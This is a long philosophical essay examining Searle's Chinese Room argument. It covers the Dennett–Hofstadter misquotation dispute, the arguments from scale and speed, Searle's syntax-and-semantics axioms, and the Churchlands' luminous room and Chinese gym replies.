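The complaint about what readers imagine comes mainly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, of Tufts University, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In his 1980 comment, Dennett called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", a term he had coined while discussing the argument with Hofstadter. An intuition pump is a thought experiment that leads its audience to a conclusion by intuition. Such thought experiments can be legitimate, and Dennett used many himself, but they are faulty if their effect depends on a detail that should make no difference.

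In 1981 Hofstadter and Dennett reprinted Searle's article in their anthology *The Mind's I*, with a reply they called a "Reflection". They thought the story worked because Searle had made the system sound tiny. They wrote that understanding belongs to the whole system, including what Searle "casually characterizes as 'a few slips of paper.'" They took this offhand comment as a sign that his own image had blinded him to the realities of the situation.

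Searle had written "bits of paper", not "a few slips of paper". In April 1982 The New York Review of Books published his review of the anthology, in which he accused the editors of fabricating a quotation, repeating it five times and basing their argument on it. He said it ran "dead opposite" to what he had said. The magazine printed a letter from Dennett in June, with a response from Searle. Dennett apologised for the slip, said it was inadvertent and promised to correct it in later printings. But he denied that it mattered, and said that once the editors had fixed the quotation, they wouldn't need to change even a comma of the Reflection.

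The difference between the two phrases matters because they suggest different amounts of paper. "A few" suggests four or five pieces, while "bits" leaves the number open. If the program fits on a few slips, it's silly to suppose that adding them to the man could produce an understanding of Chinese, and a reader who finds it silly has pictured the program correctly. If the program would fill a library, the same reaction is much less informative, because the reader hasn't been picturing a library. Dennett therefore proposed a different description, "the conjunction of a person and the Library of Congress with its attendant staff". He thought this was a fairer description of a program that could pass any Turing test, which would have to be far grander than anything yet written.

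Searle was right about what he had said. When he described the Systems Reply in 1980, he gave the man a large ledger of rules, a lot of scratch paper and data banks of Chinese symbols, so he didn't think the program was small. But a man could still have a large ledger open on his desk and get to know it. And when Searle ridiculed the reply, he mentioned only the man and "bits of paper". Hofstadter and Dennett misquoted the phrase, but they were probably right about its effect on readers.

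### How much paper it would take

A modern example gives some idea of the scale. A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Take a model with 8 billion parameters, which are the stored numbers that determine what it writes. As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. That gives

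8 billion × 2 = 16 billion operations per token.

Suppose the man does one operation a second, day and night, and never makes a mistake. There are about 31.6 million seconds in a year, so he needs

16,000,000,000 ÷ 31,600,000 ≈ 507 years

for a single token. A reply of twenty tokens, which is about one sentence, would take him more than 10,000 years, or roughly as long as people have been farming. If his rule book has 500 parameters on each page and 500 pages in each volume, it fills 32,000 volumes. He could ask for help, but to produce one token in a few seconds he would need about two operations from every person alive.

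One operation a second is also generous, since each multiplication involves numbers with several digits, and 8 billion parameters is small by current standards. Most people imagine a man who looks up a symbol, copies out another and pushes it through the slot a minute or two later. In the calculation, he would die before he finished the first character, so their picture is far from the thing they're supposed to be judging. The arithmetic doesn't show that a model of that size would understand anything, or settle whether it could pass for a native speaker in every conversation.

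Searle could make the man in the room as fast as the thought experiment requires. To chat at two tokens a second, the man would have to do 32 billion operations every second. But Searle's method was to ask what it would be like to do what the theory says minds do, and no reader can say what working at that speed would be like. She can still reason that the man would be following rules about shapes, just faster, but she is then relying on a general view about rules and shapes rather than on having imagined herself in his place.

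### Does size matter?

In a private letter, which Dennett quoted with permission, Searle wrote that no amount of paper would give the man's brain new neurophysiological powers. Dennett replied that nobody had said it would, and that the claim was that the whole system had powers the man lacked. Dennett couldn't see why Searle kept missing this.

He made the point with an earlier exchange about pizza. Dennett had once said that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle found that as implausible as saying "I digest pizza; my stomach and my digestive tract don't." In 1982 Dennett suggested changing the verb. A stomach digests pizza, but it's odd to say that a stomach *eats* pizza, and nobody would look for the part of a person that *enjoys* it, because only the person does. Dennett thought people make the same mistake in reverse when they deny that a system understands Chinese on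 the grounds that none of its parts does.

The pizza example shows that some verbs apply only to wholes, but not that this particular whole understands anything, and Searle said he had never denied that wholes can have properties their parts lack. In the June letter, he objects that the man has no way of attaching meaning to the Chinese symbols, and neither does the system, even if it's as big as the Library of Congress. He adds that no supporter of the Systems Reply "has even begun to show how it could".

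Size matters a great deal if one rejects the idea that the man and the paper together understand because it sounds ridiculous, since it sounds ridiculous mostly when people imagine a small system. Size is irrelevant, as Searle says, if one rejects the idea on a general principle about symbols and meaning, but that principle needs a defence. In 1980 he relied on both reasons. By June 1982 he relied almost entirely on the principle, which was wise, since Dennett's library weakens the appeal to how ridiculous the idea sounds. Relations between the two men didn't recover, and in a later letter to The New York Review of Books Dennett complained that Searle hadn't addressed any of his specific criticisms since 1982.

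### Where Dennett's phrase comes from

People who accuse Searle of a failure of imagination are often echoing Dennett's remark that philosophers are prone to "mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity". Dennett made the remark in his book *Consciousness Explained* (1991) about Mary, a character the philosopher Frank Jackson invented in 1982, not about Searle.

Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When she leaves and sees something red, it seems obvious that she learns what red looks like. Jackson concluded that the physical facts aren't all the facts.

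Dennett objects that readers aren't following the instructions. Knowing everything physical about colour is so far beyond any human being that people can't picture it, so they picture a woman who knows a great deal, and she would of course learn something. In his alternative ending, Mary's captors try to trick her with a bright blue banana. She isn't fooled, because she had already worked out exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her nervous system. Dennett claims only that the usual way of imagining the story doesn't prove that Mary learns something, not that his ending proves she learns nothing.

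Later in the same book, Dennett draws the parallel with the Chinese Room, complaining that Searle's audience imagines far too simple a program. But his remark about Mary combines two accusations, that people pictured the wrong thing and that they inferred what is *necessary* from what they could or couldn't picture. Anyone who uses it against Searle still has to show that he did both.

Dennett had made a similar point about Hilary Putnam three years earlier, in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988). He wrote that it is hard to tell "genuine a priori proofs of impossibility from mere failures of imagination". (An *a priori* proof doesn't depend on observation.) Putnam had suggested that a sophisticated person's background knowledge was probably too extensive to program in full into a machine. Dennett pointed out that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat was already trying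 to do this, with a project called CYC. He said that philosophers settle such questions with more analysis, while AI researchers build the system to see whether it works.

That is good advice about Putnam's doubt, but it doesn't help with Searle's. Putnam doubted that a certain machine could exist, and someone could prove him wrong by building it. Searle grants at the start that the program works perfectly but denies that it understands, so building it wouldn't refute him.

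The same essay gives a more relevant example from the seventeenth century, when Descartes predicted that no machine would ever be able to answer sensibly whatever people said to it. Descartes had seen the clockwork figures of his day, and Dennett supposes that he could tell what a thousand gears, or ten thousand, would never do. But a million tiny gears spinning millions of times a second was "not a thinkable thought" for him. The idea wasn't contradictory, but he had no way to take it seriously. Dennett thinks that when philosophers explore unfamiliar ideas, their "sense of silliness" inhibits them as much as their grasp of logic does. This describes Searle's mockery of the man and his bits of paper rather well, but it doesn't show that Searle was wrong, since some ideas that seem silly really are silly.

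Dennett repeated the complaint after 1991. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no conscious experience. In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, Dennett (1995) argued that philosophers who claim to imagine zombies always imagine something less. A true zombie would have sexual fantasies, or states that worked exactly like them, and would wonder why its pains had to hurt so much. Dennett thinks that anyone who imagines all this properly will find nothing left to remove. He compares removing consciousness while keeping every mental capacity to removing someone's health while keeping every part of the body in perfect working order.

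The charge of poor imagination is fair if a reader has forgotten some ability that the story gives the creature. But a reader who includes every ability and still thinks that something could be missing disagrees with Dennett about what a mind is. The same goes for Searle, who allows the room every answer a Chinese speaker could give and still says that it doesn't understand. Dennett may be right that there's nothing more to understanding than having the right abilities, but he needs to argue for that rather than tell Searle to imagine harder.

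### The argument from speed

Dennett did have an argument about speed, which the story leaves out. In *Fast Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett (1987) argues that a mind has to be fast enough for the world it lives in.

Dennett starts with *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A sceptic had objected that such beings couldn't have brains, because in two dimensions you can't connect even five things to one another without some of the wires crossing. Dennett answers that the signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. The brain would work, but slowly, and he writes that speed "is 'of the essence' for intelligence", since a brain isn't much use if it can't keep up with changes in its environment.

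He then applies this to computers. Most computers then did one thing at a time, while a brain does millions of things at once. Dennett cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, some 100,000 times more than the best parallel machines of the day. If the molecules inside each neuron also do some of the computing, then perhaps only living tissue could match the brain's speed. Dennett calls this suggestion inconclusive at best. But it lets him explain how biology could matter without any mystery, because neurons might be the only things that can run the right program quickly enough.

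Finally, Dennett asks us to compare two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. The slow one could be made of beer cans and string. Only the fast one can steer a body through the world, so Dennett says we may call it "literally a mind" but not the slow one. The slow machine would do just as well if the rest of the world slowed down by the same factor, so he isn't claiming that thought appears above some critical speed.

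This gives defenders of AI a new answer to the Chinese Room. They can agree that the man, the rule book and the paper don't add up to a mind, because a system that takes 507 years to produce a token is too slow to warn anyone about a fire. But they can deny that the same is true of a fast computer. The generality premise would then be false, because the computer would have something the man's set-up lacks.

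But Searle's 1982 review defines the opposing view as the claim that *any system whatever* with the right program, and the right input and output, must have mental states. Dennett's answer gives up that claim, unless running fast enough is part of having the right program, and he acknowledges this. He thinks strong AI was only ever committed to the view that remains. Searle could fairly reply that this is not the claim he attacked.

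Tim Maudlin rejected the argument from speed in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that even extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that Searle was asking about understanding, not quick-wittedness. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, their speed would show nothing about whether we understand our own languages.

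Maudlin seems to be right about understanding. Somebody who takes a month over one page of Kant may well understand it by the end, and it would be strange to say that she had to read faster to understand it. Dennett's remark about slowing down the world also brings him closer to Maudlin than he appears. For the room, a pen pal willing to wait 10,000 years for a sentence is a slowed-down world, because Searle's people outside only exchange notes with it and never ask it to catch a ball or cross a road.

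Even if slowness is irrelevant to understanding, it may well affect our judgment of it. Pinker argues that Searle has slowed the computation down so much that we no longer think of it as understanding. He borrows the Churchlands' comparison with light waves slowed until nobody can see them. This is a reason to distrust the reader's reaction to the room, and Maudlin could accept it.

### What Searle's own words rest on

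The remaining accusation is about Searle's reasoning, and the only way to test it is to look at the reason he gives in each case.

Searle says the man doesn't understand Chinese because the man looks at the symbols and doesn't know what they mean. This is obvious to the man partly because he does know what the English ones mean. One can doubt his report, but he isn't inferring it from the limits of his imagination. It's easy to imagine him understanding Chinese, since he could take lessons. Dennett likewise wrote in 1987 that Searle's case "actually depends on the 'first-person point of view'" of the man in the room. He objected that Searle had never considered that a system might grasp meanings without being conscious of doing so, which is a challenge to the introspection premise.

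A first-person report would not have satisfied Dennett. Williams and Barwich, discussing his intuition pumps, note that he held that first-person intuitions have no privileged status in philosophy, and that critics regularly accused him of ignoring obvious ones to protect his naturalism, roughly the view that the world contains only what science can study. They think there is some truth in the accusation. Searle's best evidence is first-person, the kind Dennett was least willing to accept.

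Searle's best-known remark about the man together with the paper is that it is "not easy for me to imagine" how anyone outside the grip of an ideology could find it plausible that they understand Chinese. Read literally, the remark is about other people's beliefs, though critics naturally focus on the word "imagine". Searle finds it hard to imagine how anyone could believe that the man and the paper understand Chinese, and he doesn't mention trying and failing to imagine how they could understand it. So he hasn't stated the imagination premise here. He has expressed amazement, which isn't an argument and gives someone who already finds the idea plausible no reason to reject it.

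He does have another reason, the story in which the man memorises everything, and its difficulties concern parts and wholes. In a 1982 letter he offers a further reason, that nobody has begun to show how the system could attach meaning to its symbols. This comes much closer to the imagination premise. It may well be true, but it shows only that strong AI is unsupported, and in the same letter Searle calls strong AI "demonstrably false". If he means to establish that the system couldn't attach meaning to its symbols, he needs something like the premise his critics attribute to him.

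### Beer cans and burning buildings

Searle's review contains a thought experiment with no person in it. He imagines a computer built from millions or billions of old beer cans and driven by levers and windmills. It runs a program that simulates thirst, with the cans banging together in the same pattern as the neurons firing in a thirsty brain. At the end, a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. Searle then asks whether anyone supposes that this apparatus is literally thirsty.

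Most people would say the cans aren't thirsty. But this story has no man who can report that he isn't thirsty, so Searle is relying on how absurd the cans look. The name "intuition pump" fits this story better than it fits the Chinese Room, and Block's complaint applies to it in full.

Searle does have an argument leading up to it. A computer simulation of a five-alarm fire won't burn down the neighbourhood, and a simulation of lactation won't produce milk, so he asks why a simulation of thirst should produce thirst. This is a good question that doesn't depend on anybody's powers of imagination. Dennett gives a good answer in his letter, which is that a computer running an oil refinery really controls the refinery rather than simulating control. A program can only simulate fire and milk, but it can provide control once it is connected to the right equipment. The same seems to be true of arithmetic,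 since there isn't much difference between simulating a sum and doing one. The question is then whether understanding is more like milk or more like control, and the absurdity of the beer cans doesn't help us decide.

The water pipes, which stand in for the neurons of a Chinese speaker, are a mixed case. Searle says that neither the man working the valves nor the pipes understand Chinese. To those who would say that the man and the pipes understand it together, he replies that the man could in principle learn the structure of the pipes and go through all the firings in his head.

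So Searle does offer more than a feeling, but it is the memorising story again. That story applies poorly to the pipes, because no water flows when the man runs through the firings in his head. If the man then understands nothing, that is evidence about a man thinking about pipes. Searle has only what the encyclopedia calls a "Leibnizian intuition" about the pipes themselves.

### Leibniz's mill

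The intuition is named after the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716). In section 17 of his *Monadology*, he imagines a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, and enlarges it in proportion until a visitor can walk around inside it as if it were a mill. The visitor sees parts pushing one another and "never anything by which to explain a perception". Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, which has no parts, rather than to a machine.

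This argument does seem to need the imagination premise. The visitor looks at the machinery, can't see how it could add up to a perception, and infers that it doesn't. But he might be standing in the middle of a perception and not recognise it, as someone walking through a giant radio might not recognise a Beethoven symphony.

Searle improved on Leibniz's mill by putting a person to work in it. Leibniz's visitor only watches, and can report only that he doesn't see any perception. The man in the room carries out every step himself, so he can say from his own experience that doing so hasn't taught him Chinese. The charge of failed imagination therefore works much better against Leibniz. But Searle has this advantage only when the question is about the man. With the beer cans, and with the pipes once we stop asking about the man at the valves, we are again watching moving parts and can report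 only that we don't see any understanding.

### Neurons look no better

Brains have moving parts too, so looking at a system's parts is a poor way to judge whether it understands. If you enlarged a brain until you could walk between the neurons, you would see chemicals being released and nothing that looked like understanding English. David Cole makes the same point from the neurons' perspective, imagining conscious neurons that can't believe their work adds up to someone who understands English. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on AI, argued in 2002 that one could turn Searle's argument around to show that human brains don't understand anything, since they only manipulate chemical concentrations that mean nothing in themselves.

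Searle was never much troubled by this. He opened the abstract of his 1980 article by assuming, as an empirical fact, that intentionality is a product of causal features of the brain. In 1982 he repeated that we know brain processes cause mental phenomena. In 1990 he told The New York Review of Books that he took it "as a fact" that certain specific neurobiological processes cause consciousness, though they were still largely unknown. On this view, we don't have to imagine how neurons cause consciousness because we already know that they do, and nobody has such knowledge about pipes or programs.

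He has a point. If two unlikely-looking people say they can juggle, and you have seen only one of them do it, you have more reason to believe her. Dennett asked in 1987 how far this knowledge extends, since each of us knows directly only about our own case. He suggested that the brains of left-handed people might merely mimic the real thing. Searle would say that this is silly, and that other people have brains like his. That is a good reason to believe that left-handers have minds, but it isn't a reason to believe that pipes don't.

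If you've seen one unlikely-looking person juggle, you should also put less trust in your sense of who looks likely to juggle. The same applies to our sense of what can understand. If the imagination premise were true, whatever we can't imagine amounting to understanding wouldn't amount to it. Most of us can't imagine how squirts of chemicals amount to understanding, so brains wouldn't understand anything. But Searle insists that they do, which commits him to rejecting the imagination premise. In his June letter, he offers a model of how brains can do this by comparing mental states with the liquidity of water. No single molecule is liquid, yet the liquidity is a real feature of the water, and the molecules cause it. Someone who had only inspected molecules one at a time might not have predicted that.

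It would therefore be unfair to say that Searle's whole argument rests on a premise he was committed to rejecting. He could hold the weaker premise that if we can't see how something could understand, and have no independent evidence that it does, we shouldn't believe that it does. That premise is reasonable when applied to beer cans, but it would only leave strong AI unproven, and Searle claimed to have refuted it. To refute it, he has to show that handling symbols by their shape *never* yields meaning by itself, no matter how large or fast the system is, or how well anyone can picture it. In the 1982 review, he says the point of the whole exercise is "that from syntax alone you don't get semantics".

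## Searle's answer in three premises, 1984 to 1995

In 1984 Searle turned that sentence about syntax and semantics into a premise. He gave the BBC's Reith Lectures that year, and in *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of the book that came out of them, he wrote his argument down line by line so that readers could check whether it was valid. The best-known version appeared in January 1990, when *Scientific American* printed an article by Searle alongside one by two of his critics. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, calls the premises "axioms" and argues like this:

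1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.
4. So programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds.

"Constitutive of" and "sufficient for" are different relations. Being beheaded is sufficient for being dead, but being dead doesn't consist in being beheaded. Being a bachelor does consist in being an unmarried man. Searle denies both that meaning consists in handling symbols by their shape and that handling them this way guarantees meaning.

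This argument doesn't mention the man or the room. If it works, Searle doesn't need to claim that the man would know if he understood Chinese, or that a system can't understand what the man inside it doesn't, and he doesn't need the imagination premise. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which of the three premises is false or find a fault in the logic.

### Whether the conclusion follows

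The argument is valid. Suppose some program were sufficient for having a mind. Since minds have contents, the program would also be sufficient for having contents. But a program is just syntax, so some syntax would be sufficient for semantics, which contradicts the third premise.

The first premise has to be that programs are *only* syntactic, because English sentences also have a syntax and still have meaning. Searle put it that way in 1984, when he wrote that a program's formal structure entirely defines it.

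The third premise, that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, also has to be read strongly for Searle's argument to work. On a weak reading, it means only that there can be syntax without semantics, just as there can be a heap of bricks without an arch, even though bricks put together in the right way do make an arch. Everyone can agree with that, since nobody thinks a payroll program has thoughts about the staff. But it shows only that having some program or other doesn't guarantee a mind, and defenders of strong AI never said it did. To refute them, Searle needs the much stronger claim that *no* arrangement of symbols and rules, however large or intricate, is enough for meaning. He clearly intends the strong claim, since the conclusion in the version that Dennett quotes in *Fast Thinking* covers "any program".

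The three premises, properly read, are enough for Searle's conclusion, so in one way he has answered the complaint that he left something out. But anyone can make an argument valid by adding a strong enough premise, and Searle's third premise is very strong. It now includes the old generality premise, that what holds of one man and one program holds of all computers and all programs.

In 1984 Searle said that nearly everybody in the dispute accepted his premises. As examples, he said that most AI enthusiasts agree that brain processes cause mental states (an extra premise, which he used to draw further conclusions about brains) and that programs are purely formal. His examples didn't include the premise they reject, which is that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics.

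### What the room is for

Searle gives more than one reason to believe the third premise. In 1990 he introduces it as the point that the Chinese Room "demonstrated", but a few lines later he says it is, at one level, true by definition. In 1984 he had called it a conceptual truth and said the point of the room was to remind us of something we had known all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy both treat the thought experiment as support for the premise.

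A reminder, unlike a demonstration, doesn't have to establish that something is true. If you remind a friend that her train leaves at six, the departure time doesn't depend on what you say, and she can check the timetable. If she has only your word to go on, your reliability matters a great deal.

If the room is meant to demonstrate the third premise, Searle still has to get from one man's ignorance of Chinese to the claim that symbol handling never produces meaning, and the new argument has all the gaps of the 1980 one.

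Searle's later replies to his critics show how hard it is to avoid circularity. In *Can Computers Think?* he answers the Systems Reply by saying that the system has no way to get from the syntax to the semantics. In 1990 he says the reply fails "on purely logical grounds", because shuffling symbols gives the whole room no more access to their meanings than it gives the man. Both answers use the third premise to show that the system doesn't understand. But if the room is the evidence for the third premise, he has to show that the system doesn't understand before he can rely on that premise.

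Searle does repeat the story in which the man memorises everything, which would remove the circularity if it worked. But the story still relies on the part-whole premise, and he offers no new defence of that premise.

### True by definition

Alternatively, the third premise may need no evidence because it follows from what the words mean. This is plainly right in logic, where logicians often invent a language by listing symbols and rules for rearranging them, and only afterwards say what the symbols stand for, if they say so at all.

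Suppose a tiny language has one rule: if you have a string of the form A ★ B, you may write down A. You could apply this rule without knowing what the star means. If it means "and", the rule is good, because if it's raining and cold, it's raining. If it means "or", the rule is bad, because "it's raining or snowing" can be true when it's only snowing. The rule is the same either way, so studying it won't tell you which meaning is right, and somebody has to supply one.

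In the 1990 article, Searle argues that a computer's symbols have no meaning of their own. He imagines getting bored in the room and deciding to treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves. A woman looking in through the window decides that they are stock-market predictions. Searle asks whether the system is now giving off a Chinese semantics, a chess semantics or both.

This is a good challenge, because anyone who thinks the room understands Chinese should be able to say what makes its activity about hamburgers rather than bishops. But the possibility of another reading doesn't show that there was no meaning to begin with. If a spy read your shopping list as a report on troop movements, with eggs for tanks, you would still have been thinking about eggs when you wrote it. Nor does the man change what the room does by interpreting the symbols as chess. If someone passes in a question about a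 burned hamburger, the reply will still be a sensible one about a hamburger, and it probably won't be a legal chess move under any code the man fixed in advance.

There is a more serious problem with the appeal to definitions. "Formal" can mean two things in this argument:

- Something is formal if it works by the shapes of symbols, without consulting what they mean.
- Something is formal if it has no meaning of its own.

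If "formal" means working by shape alone, programs are formal by definition. The premise that being formal isn't enough for semantics is true by definition when "formal" means lacking content. Searle needs both premises to be true in the same sense of "formal", and no definition makes them so. He has to show that whatever works by shape alone has no meaning of its own.

Brains give some reason to doubt this. Roughly, a chemical that one neuron releases acts on the next because the molecule fits a receptor there, whatever the person is thinking about. Each step in the process depends on physical properties such as shape and charge, yet the person's thoughts are still about something. Searle would answer that a brain does more than run a formal process, because it has biological powers that a program lacks. He may be right, but that is a claim about how brains produce meaning, and nobody can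 settle it by defining "syntax".

### The charge of begging the question

In *Could a Machine Think?*, published alongside Searle's article in *Scientific American*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990) accuse him of begging the question, or assuming what he is supposed to prove. They point out that his third premise becomes his conclusion if you replace "syntax" with "programs" and "semantics" with "minds". The other two premises do little more than permit this substitution, so the Churchlands say the third is already carrying "90 percent of the weight".

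The Churchlands point out that classical AI, the attempt to produce intelligence by writing rules for manipulating symbols, was based on the hypothesis that the third premise is false. Its researchers supposed that the right pattern of activity among symbols, with suitable inputs and outputs, would produce the same mental states that people have. The Churchlands allow that the third premise might be true, but they say Searle isn't entitled to claim that he knows it is.

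According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Crane made the same charge in *The Mechanical Mind* (1991). He wrote that Searle in effect just denies the central thesis of AI, that thinking is formal symbol manipulation, but added that Searle's assumption seemed correct to him. These views are consistent, because an argument that begs the question can have true premises and a true conclusion while giving someone who doubts the conclusion no reason to accept it.

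Searle admits in the 1990 article that he didn't spend much time arguing for the premise, because he takes it to be a logical truth. He likewise says in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the argument rests on the "simple logical truth" that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor sufficient for it.

If that were right, it would be a good answer. Suppose you doubt that there are twelve chairs in a room, and someone shows you three rows of four. You can't complain that she assumed three fours are twelve, because denying it leads to a contradiction. Searle says that trying to imagine his premise is false leads to inconsistencies in the same way, and he offers the chess story as proof. But the story only raises an awkward question for his opponents about where the meaning comes from, and they can fail to answer it without contradicting themselves.

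Searle is right that the *idea* of symbol handling is different from the *idea* of meaning. But two different ideas can turn out to be ideas of the same thing. The Churchlands use their best-known example to argue this.

### The luminous room

In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Churchland and Churchland imagine a critic of the time who argues against him in Searle's style:

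1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance.
4. So electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light.

To support the third premise, the critic describes a man pumping a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room ought to be luminous. The critic objects that everybody who has played with magnets knows the room will stay pitch-black, and finds it inconceivable that anyone could make light just by moving forces around.

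Some arithmetic shows what has gone wrong. Suppose the man moves the magnet up and down three times a second. The waves travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so each wave is

300,000 ÷ 3 = 100,000 kilometres long,

or almost eight times the diameter of the Earth. The waves of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. Visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second, so the man would have to move his magnet more than 10¹⁴ times faster before anyone saw a glow. (The Churchlands put the shortfall at a factor of 10¹⁵, which is about right for a man who takes two seconds over each stroke.) The room contains exactly the kind of wave Maxwell described, but the waves are far too long and too weak for a human eye to detect. That the room looks dark is just what Maxwell's theory would lead us to expect, so it can't count against the theory.

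The Churchlands add that Maxwell would have struggled to convince anyone. If he had said the frequency was too low, the critic would have answered that frequency was irrelevant, since the room already contained everything Maxwell considered essential to light. If he had insisted that the room was full of very feeble light, people would have laughed. He could only deny the third premise, say that the dark room showed nothing, and ask for more research.

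The Churchlands think defenders of classical AI should respond to Searle in the same way, because we know too little about how meaning arises to give much weight to how "semantically dark" his room may look. They compare him with Bishop Berkeley, who found it unintelligible that waves in the air could by themselves be sound, and with Blake and Goethe, who couldn't conceive of particles as light. These are failures of imagination, and a year before Dennett's remark about Mary, the Churchlands accused Searle of the same failure, mistaking the limits of his imagination, or his readers', for the limits of reality.

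The analogy isn't exact. In the Maxwell story, the dark room does contain a faint kind of light, but the Churchlands don't believe the Chinese Room has a faint kind of understanding. They agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They also expect classical AI to fail, because brains work quite differently from machines that follow rules one at a time. They argue only that Searle hasn't proved that it will fail.

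### Light and causal powers

Searle replies that the two cases aren't alike, because light can be explained entirely in physical terms. Electromagnetic waves are physical and affect other physical things, so physicists could investigate their other effects. The 0s and 1s of a program are abstract, and ink, voltages or beer cans can all represent them. As symbols, he says, they have no physical powers, and their abstract properties are already well known, so there is nothing for further research to find.

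Searle then presents the Churchlands with a dilemma. If they mean syntax in the abstract, it can't cause anything, so the comparison with electromagnetism fails. If they mean the physical machine that runs the program, the comparison makes sense but doesn't support strong AI, according to which the machine's physical details don't matter. He grants that it is logically possible for a machine to give off consciousness the way his own computers give off heat and a hum. He considers this scientifically out of the question, but says the Chinese Room was never meant to refute it.

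This reply is partly convincing. Maxwell had calculated that his waves should travel at close to the measured speed of light, which would have been a remarkable coincidence if light were something else. In 1990 nobody could point to comparable evidence that manipulating symbols can produce meaning. The luminous room shows that Searle could be wrong in the way Maxwell's critic was, but it gives no reason to think he is.

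The claim that we already know everything relevant about 0s and 1s is much weaker. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet nobody can tell by reading them whether White can always force a win. Simple rules can have consequences that take centuries to find. Searle could answer that these consequences are just more facts about chess, and that no number of them is enough for meaning. But that answer restates the third premise, which the reply was supposed to defend.

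Searle's dilemma also leaves out a possibility that he mentions himself. He says that the only power symbols have, as symbols, is to cause the program's next step when the machine is running. That is a real causal power, and a machine has it whether it is made of chips or beer cans. Functionalists are interested in patterns of causes that don't depend on the material, and these patterns are neither abstract symbols nor the physics of one particular machine.

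### The Chinese gym

The Churchlands put their own hopes in neural networks. In a simple network, each unit adds up the signals it gets from the layer of units before it, giving some connections more weight than others, and passes on a signal. The builders show the network examples and adjust the weights until it gives the right outputs, so nobody has to write rules for the task. Since such a network doesn't manipulate symbols according to rules of the classical kind, Churchland and Churchland say that Searle's argument wouldn't apply to it even if the argument were sound.

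In reply, Searle imagined a gymnasium full of English-speaking men who carry out the operations of the units and connections in a neural network. Together they produce correct answers to questions in Chinese. He says that none of them speaks a word of Chinese, and that the system as a whole has no way to learn what any Chinese word means.

The Churchlands reply that no neuron understands English either, and yet a whole brain does. They also complain about the size of the gym. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 10³ connections each, which makes at least

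10¹¹ × 10³ = 10¹⁴ connections.

If each connection needs a child to run messages between the adults, Searle would need the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. The Churchlands think that if someone organised such a crowd into a faithful copy of a brain, we should presume it could think, though they admit there would be no guarantee. The philosopher Jack Copeland, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds the step from part to whole "even more glaring" here than in the original story. He is right that the failure of the people in the gym to understand doesn't show whether the gym as a whole understands.

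Searle has a better argument than the gym. A serial computer, which does one thing at a time, can compute anything a parallel one can, and in 1990 most people who experimented with neural networks ran them on serial machines. The man in the room could therefore do the network's calculations by hand. Searle says that if the man doesn't come to understand Chinese by doing them, the network doesn't come to understand it just by computing either.

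This moves the argument from the gym back to the man. It also depends on treating two processes as the same computation because they give the same results, which Sprevak's work on program portability gives us reason to question. And it leaves open the possibility that something other than the man understands. Searle allows that a big enough gym might have mental features that arise from its size and complexity, as a brain does. "That is, of course, a possibility," he writes, "but it has nothing to do with computation." But if the mental features came from how the people were organised, and the network's program specified that organisation, it's hard to see why computation would have nothing to do with them. Whether it does depends on what one means by running a program.

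### Recipes and cakes

"Program" can refer to a set of instructions or to what happens when a machine carries them out. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett observes that a program sitting on a shelf can't even add 2 and 2. If Searle's conclusion is that such a program isn't sufficient for a mind, it's true, but nobody had denied it. Dennett assumes that Searle means a running program, but he suspects that some readers find the conclusion obvious because they are half thinking of the one on the shelf.

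The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parody that the philosopher David Chalmers published in 1996. It goes roughly like this:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Cakes are crumbly.
3. Syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness.
4. So implementing a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake.

The premises seem plausible if they are about the words on a recipe card, since the words aren't crumbly. But the conclusion is about *following* the recipe, which does produce a cake. Similarly, Searle's first premise is most plausible as a claim about the text of a program, or the abstract instructions it expresses, but strong AI is a claim about running the program.

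The parody does show that moving from the instructions to the activity requires further argument. But Searle can fairly reply that a cake is crumbly because of the flour and butter, and that following the same steps with sand and glue won't produce a cake. Strong AI, by contrast, holds that the materials don't matter, so its defenders can't say that the machine's materials supply whatever the program lacks.

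A better comparison for them is sorting. The text of a sorting program won't alphabetize a stack of exam papers, but anything that carries out the program will, whether it is a robot or a clerk. The power to sort comes from the way each step depends on the last, not from the text or from the material of whatever carries it out. Dennett describes programming as rearranging what an object will do next, given the state it is in, and thinks this is what could give something a mind.

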